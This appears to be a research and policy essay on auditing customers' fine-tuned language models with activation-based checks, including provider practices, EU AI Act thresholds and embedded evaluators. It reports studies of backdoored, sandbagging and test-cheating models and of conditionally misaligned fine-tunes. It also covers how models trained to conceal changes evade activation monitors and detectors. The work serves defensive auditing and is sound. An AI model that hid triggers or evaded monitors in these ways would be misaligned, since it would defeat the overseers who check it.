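DarkIdol's result is less surprising if separation measures whether a model recognises harmful requests rather than whether it refuses them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of what was harmful.

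Models can learn to recognize harmful prompts before any safety training. Across 12 small models, Llorente-Saguer could detect harmful prompts about equally well in untuned models, safety-trained ones and versions with their refusals removed. Similarly, in Messenger's appendix, Gemma 2 9B scored 5.29 before safety training and 4.66 after it, so AMS would have passed a Gemma model that had never learned to refuse.

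The results in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) hint at what a better check might measure. Six safety-trained models almost never refused after being fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples each. A probe built from the original model still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But in 49 of 72 tests, the probe's original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts had shifted in the same direction.

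Separation can't detect that kind of movement. If fine-tuning lowered every score in the AMS example by 5, the averages would fall from 9 and 3 to 4 and −2, but the separation would still be 4. Projecting the activation shift onto the original direction would give −5 for every prompt.

An auditor with the base model might therefore detect some fine-tunes that AMS can't. Messenger did not report this projection for DarkIdol, so we don't know whether it would have detected that model. An auditor would also need to know how far harmless fine-tuning moves the same scores.

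### Three ways a trait profile can miss harm

A trait profile measures the shift, but it can still miss a harmful fine-tune. One reason is that the change may lie outside the directions on the auditor's list, even when the list includes the right concept. Llorente-Saguer built two directions for harmful intent from the same layer, one using the whole prompt and the other using its last token. Both detected harmful prompts well, but they were about 73° apart. If a fine-tune moved a model 2 units along one of them, its projection onto the other would be only 2 × cos 73°, or about 0.6, which is too small to trigger an alarm set at 1.

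The change may also appear only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose a trigger moves a model's harmlessness projection by −6. If one of the 115 neutral prompts contains it, the average moves by −6/115, or about −0.05, and if none does, the average doesn't move. Zhong and Raghunathan raise this as a general problem for activation-based methods, which often need inputs similar to the unknown training data.

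A customer can create such a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. After further training on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, models looked safe on the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the insecure code.

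The cue can be an ordinary subject, such as fishing. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers to that question were misaligned.

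Dubiński and colleagues tested behaviour, so their results don't show what a trait profile would have measured. But the results expose a gap in the published error rates, because Nghiem and colleagues decided which checkpoints were dangerous by asking ordinary questions, without cues that resembled the training data. They would probably have labelled the fish-recipe model safe and counted a monitor as correct for passing it. A provider with the training file can add test prompts that resemble it, and so can the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues.

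A harmful change can also be too small to stand out from the variation among harmless fine-tunes. In the earlier threshold example, harmless fine-tunes averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the check flagged scores above 0.18. If harmful fine-tunes average 0.14 with the same spread, the check catches only about 15% of them. To catch 90%, their average would have to reach about 0.23. Using more prompts makes each fine-tune's score more precise, but it can't remove real differences between harmless fine-tunes.

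A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful cases when few false positives are allowed. Llorente-Saguer's best direction had an average AUROC of 0.982 for detecting harmful prompts, but it caught only about 80% of them at a 1% false positive rate. A separate safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30%. Ordinary training choices can weaken the signal further. Diluting the training data did this for the Activation Difference Lens, and using low-rank adapters did it for CANARY.

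### Searching for hidden triggers

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a way to look for triggers without knowing what they are. An auditor using their method goes through three steps:

1. Choose a public model that is presumed clean and preferably related to the suspect. This is the reference.
2. Fine-tune the reference until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts.
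3. Run a wide range of new prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

The second step trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's normal processing, including most harmless effects of its fine-tuning. Since ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger it.

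Prompts that resemble the trigger can also produce a difference. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Neither kind set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the ranking might guess the actual trigger.

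Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The table shows some of the results. The ranking score measures how close to the top the relevant groups ranked, where 1 is a perfect order. The last column shows how many standard deviations the prompts that trigger the behaviour stood above ordinary ones.

| Suspect model | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Height of trigger prompts |
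|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Political backdoor for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| Sleeper agent with a fixed trigger word | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 that underperforms on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| OLMo that cheats on programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B, possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

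The method worked well on most of the planted behaviours. Results for censorship were much weaker, and for DeepSeek no relevant group reached the top ten. The perfect score for OLMo also calls for caution, because the pool contained only one relevant group and its training had focused on that subject.

If a trigger is made of arbitrary characters, there are no similar prompts for an auditor to find. Two Llama 2 models answered harmful requests when the prompt ended with such a string. The strings scored very high, but an auditor would have to know them to test them. The models also differed from their references on harmful requests without the string. That could alert an auditor, but two independently trained models will differ somewhat on those requests anyway.

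The method can also fail when a fine-tune behaves badly on ordinary prompts, because the reference learns to reproduce that behaviour and the difference between them disappears. A trait profile is better suited to such broad changes, so the two methods could complement each other.

Using both would take far more computation than a trait profile alone, because the auditor has to fine-tune a complete reference model for every suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their results table includes no clean suspect, so it gives no false positive rate. Some prompts will rank highest for any model, and a person still has to decide whether they reveal anything. The researchers warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate.

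### When the customer wants to pass

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model trained to avoid triggering internal monitors can learn to evade even monitors it did not encounter in training. Without such training, only three of ten models could shift a monitor's reading.

One early response to this problem was to combine several detectors. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) trained detectors on the internal activity of backdoored Llama models during normal use, then used them to flag anything unusual. After concealment training, one detector's catch rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 100% to 17%, while another still caught every harmful case. Flagging a case whenever at least one detector flagged it caught 96% to 100% of harmful cases across all the experiments.

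Those catch rates overstate how well the alarm works, because they count only harmful cases. A detector that flagged every input would also score 100%. The combined alarm's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.87, which suggests it could not catch nearly all harmful cases without also flagging many harmless inputs.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried six times to conceal their Harry Potter backdoor. Before concealment, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the Harry Potter prompts ranked first of the 518 groups. Concealment reduced its success rate to between 13% and 48%, and they conclude that hiding the behaviour also damages it. But in five of the six attempts, the Harry Potter group fell out of the top ten, and one of those five backdoors still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the ten highest groups would have missed it, and a backdoor that works about half the time can still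 do serious harm.

A customer may find it easier to conceal a change if they can see the auditor's directions. A provider that keeps its model's weights private can keep the directions private too, but anyone can rebuild a public model's directions from a published recipe. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) reports that attackers who could approximate an ordinary activation probe succeeded against it 93% of the time, compared with 37% against a detector that used a secret key. Those attacks used prompts rather than fine-tunes, but they suggest that leaving a direction unpublished offers little protection when others can reconstruct it.

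Nghiem and colleagues measured their 1.8% miss rate on fine-tunes that nobody had designed to pass the monitor. Chaudhary and Barez tested concealment both with and without knowledge of a detector, but their detectors looked for individual harmful inputs, and the tests with that knowledge targeted only one type of detector. Haselhorst and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the method but not the auditor's prompts. None of the three groups trained a fine-tune to conceal its changes from a trait profile, so the miss rate for a customer who knows the trait directions could be far higher than 1.8%.

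## Who could run the check

The quality of the check depends on who runs it. A company that sells fine-tuning has the model from before and after fine-tuning, as well as the training file. If it keeps past customers' models, it can also calibrate the check on the harmless ones. A website that hosts public models has the tuned model but rarely the training data, and a regulator usually has neither.

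The table shows what each of them can do without anyone else's cooperation.

| Check | Fine-tuning provider | Host of open weights | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait profile | Yes | If it has the right base model | No |
| Google's AMS scan of a single model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search of the training file | Yes | No | No |
| Questions to the fine-tuned model | Yes | Yes | Only if the public can use it |

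### What fine-tuning services check now

OpenAI's *Model optimization* still lists the GPT-4.1 models for existing customers to tune. Most of these fine-tunes won't last long, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027, eight days after it stops taking new fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft planned to let existing customers tune GPT-4o until at least September 2026 and to keep the tuned models running until March 31, 2027. Its Foundry service also offers fine-tuning of open models, such as Mistral's. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite among the models customers can tune.

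OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all describe safety checks. OpenAI tests each finished fine-tune in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft screens the training file before training and tests the model's responses afterward. If the file screening finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a list of the types of harm and isn't charged. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that screen for harmful content once a customer's model is in use, with no human review of users' prompts or the model's responses.

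None of these checks uses activations. The companies may do more than they publish, but the checks they describe all work on text.

OpenAI's 13 categories cover the content of an answer, and none is for flattery or dishonesty. A fine-tune that agreed with whatever its users believed could pass all 13. A trait profile would at least give the company a reading on sycophancy, although the evidence for such readings is weaker for sycophancy than for general misalignment.

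A provider could add a trait profile without reading any customer's conversations, because it would use its own prompts. It could also repeat the measurement whenever researchers find a new direction worth tracking. This is easiest when the provider keeps the weights. For example, customers can't download the models they tune for Microsoft's serverless service.

OpenAI's customers can start a job from an earlier fine-tune, so the company should measure the shift from its own original model. Otherwise, several small changes could add up unnoticed. OpenAI also saves checkpoints only at the end of each of the last three passes through the training data, whereas Nghiem and colleagues saved one every ten steps. An OpenAI customer could therefore lose much more of the training by going back to the last safe checkpoint.

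### When only the weights are available

A host first has to identify the base model to compare against. If the uploader names one, the host can test the claim by subtracting that model's weights from the uploaded ones. A rank-4 adapter changes each weight matrix along at most four directions, so almost all of the difference lies in those four if the claim is true, instead of spreading over thousands. Full fine-tuning leaves no such pattern, but the tuned weights should still be far closer to the right base model than to a separately trained one.

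The host can compute a trait profile once it has the base model, but it still needs harmless fine-tunes to set the threshold. Its uploaders use many training methods, so no single collection of harmless fine-tunes will suit them all. The host could offer to label a model as checked if the uploader shares its training data. Honest uploaders would have some reason to accept, but a refusal would be weak evidence of a problem, since many companies can't publish their data.

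The host should run the check before it publishes the model, because removing the model later won't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### What a regulator can ask for

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain who counts as a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold. Those who exceed it have provider duties only for their modification.

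According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

These thresholds are far above the compute used in any of the experiments on emergent misalignment. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so to reach the threshold a fine-tune has to process about a third as much text as the original training did. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tune would need 5 trillion. A fine-tune on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses half a million, or one ten-millionth of the threshold. Compute is a poor guide to whether somebody has built a more harmful model, though it may be a reasonable guide to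 whether they have built a more capable one.

The threshold applies only to outsiders. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A fine-tuning service doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the customer chooses the data but the provider runs the training.

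When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can request access to the model itself through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, though "other technical means" could plausibly include them. It covers evaluations of particular models, for example when a provider's documents haven't settled whether the provider complies, so it is an unlikely basis for routine checks on thousands of customers' fine-tunes.

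A regulator could learn a lot about a provider's check by testing it from outside, without seeing any activations. With the provider's agreement, the regulator's staff could sign up as customers, submit harmless and harmful training files, and count which models the service blocks. At the $120 average price in Egler and colleagues' experiment, 300 harmless fine-tunes would cost about $36,000. If the service blocked none of them, its false positive rate on that kind of data would probably be below 1%. The provider's agreement matters because submitting harmful files could otherwise break its rules, but the provider shouldn't know which accounts belong to the regulator.

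### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could also run the check from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within fixed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

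OpenAI gives less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, they can see model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

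Transluce has six weeks for its pilot with OpenAI, in which its staff can question a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive.

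Goodfire's assignment is the closest to an activation audit. Its researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

These assessments cover the companies' own models, so auditing customers' fine-tunes would need a new agreement. An evaluator could audit the provider's check rather than inspect every fine-tune. It could rebuild the directions, recompute the error rates from stored models, and test the check on harmful fine-tunes that the provider's team has never seen. A regulator could then rely on the evaluator's report rather than hold the weights itself. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could help with the funding, access and independence of such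 evaluators.

### What a report should contain

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes public reports that verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. "This fine-tune is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, of 300 harmless fine-tunes trained from the same base model with the same settings, 3 moved as far from harmlessness as this one. Another researcher could test that claim by repeating the experiment.

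The report has to identify both models exactly. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole weights file, would identify each one, because changing any weight changes the string. A name isn't enough, since OpenAI's retirement schedule lists two dated versions of GPT-4o. For a low-rank adapter, the report needs one hash for the base model and one for the adapter.

Readers also need evidence that the audited model is the one that customers use. A provider could audit the right file and then serve a compressed copy, or attach the wrong adapter. The provider's servers can record a model's hash each time they load it, and an on-site evaluator could inspect those records. An outside evaluator could send fixed prompts to the live model and compare its token probabilities with those that the auditor recorded. A large mismatch would show that something had changed, but a match would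 be weaker evidence because the two models might differ only on prompts that contain a trigger.

For the measurement itself, the report should give:

- the prompts, the layer and the token where the auditor read the activations
- the instructions or answers that produced each direction, and the results of any random controls
- the threshold, and whether the auditor set it before seeing this fine-tune
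- the number of harmless fine-tunes behind the false positive rate, and how they were trained
- the miss rate for each kind of harm, with a list of kinds that nobody tested

Leaving out even a small detail can make a result hard to reproduce. For example, rewording the instructions used to derive their trait directions raised Nghiem and colleagues' miss rate. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as saying that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

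A report should also state what the auditor was unable to see or publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. Transluce plans to list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

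### Publishing the directions

If a provider publishes its directions, other researchers can test whether the "harmlessness" direction partly measures refusal, or whether using a different set of questions changes the result. But a customer who has the directions may be able to train a model that passes the check.

The arguments for and against publishing the trait directions are both weaker for a closed model. Neither customers who fine-tune it through a service nor outside researchers can read its activations. The directions alone would therefore be of limited use to customers trying to pass the check, and researchers couldn't do much with them. It makes sense to give the directions to an evaluator with internal access and publish the recipe, the controls and the error rates.

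For an open model, outsiders can test the trait directions, but a determined customer can also build similar ones from any published recipe. Keeping the directions secret may still help a little, because vectors for the same trait can point in quite different directions, as the three "evil" ones in OLMo-3 did, so a customer's copy might not match the original closely. But relying on this would be unwise, and secrecy would also hide the directions from the researchers most likely to notice if they measure the wrong thing.

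The auditor of an open model could publish its main trait directions and keep some prompts and a few extra directions secret. Before auditing anybody, it could publish a hash of the file that holds the secret material. An evaluator who later received the file could use the hash to confirm that the auditor hadn't changed the contents to suit a result. A model that a customer had trained to look normal on the published directions might still show a shift on the secret directions, although nobody has tested this for trait profiles.

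### After a flag

A flag should delay a model's release and start a fuller audit of its data and behaviour. It shouldn't permanently block the customer, because most flags are wrong when harmful fine-tunes are rare.

The right response is less obvious if the audit then finds nothing. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 fine-tunes, the better screen flags 239 models that the audit then passes. Of these, 43 (18%) are harmful, compared with 1% of all the fine-tunes before any check. It would be careless to release all 239 without further conditions, but refusing them would punish 196 customers who had done nothing wrong. The provider could run a second, longer audit, or release the model and monitor its answers for a few weeks.

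Customers can't respond to a flag unless they know what went wrong. OpenAI tells them which categories their model failed, and its guide suggests retraining with better examples but doesn't describe an appeal process. A trait profile would be harder to respond to, because a clinic told that its model scored −0.27 on harmlessness can't check the number or identify the training examples that caused it. If the provider instead sends the questions the model answered badly, the clinic can fix the data or explain why the answers are correct.

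Customers who appeal should be able to add context, for example, that the insecure code in their training file comes from a course on secure programming. Someone who did not make the first decision should then regrade the answers and, if a harmless fine-tune on the same subject exists, compare the model with it. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets it take disputes to executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Most customers wouldn't need to go that far, but someone outside the team that sells fine-tuning should still make the final decision.

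The provider can explain a rejection without giving the exact score or threshold. An honest customer mainly needs to see the answers that failed, and precise scores could help a dishonest one adjust the next attempt. For the same reason, the provider should review repeated submissions from one customer together.
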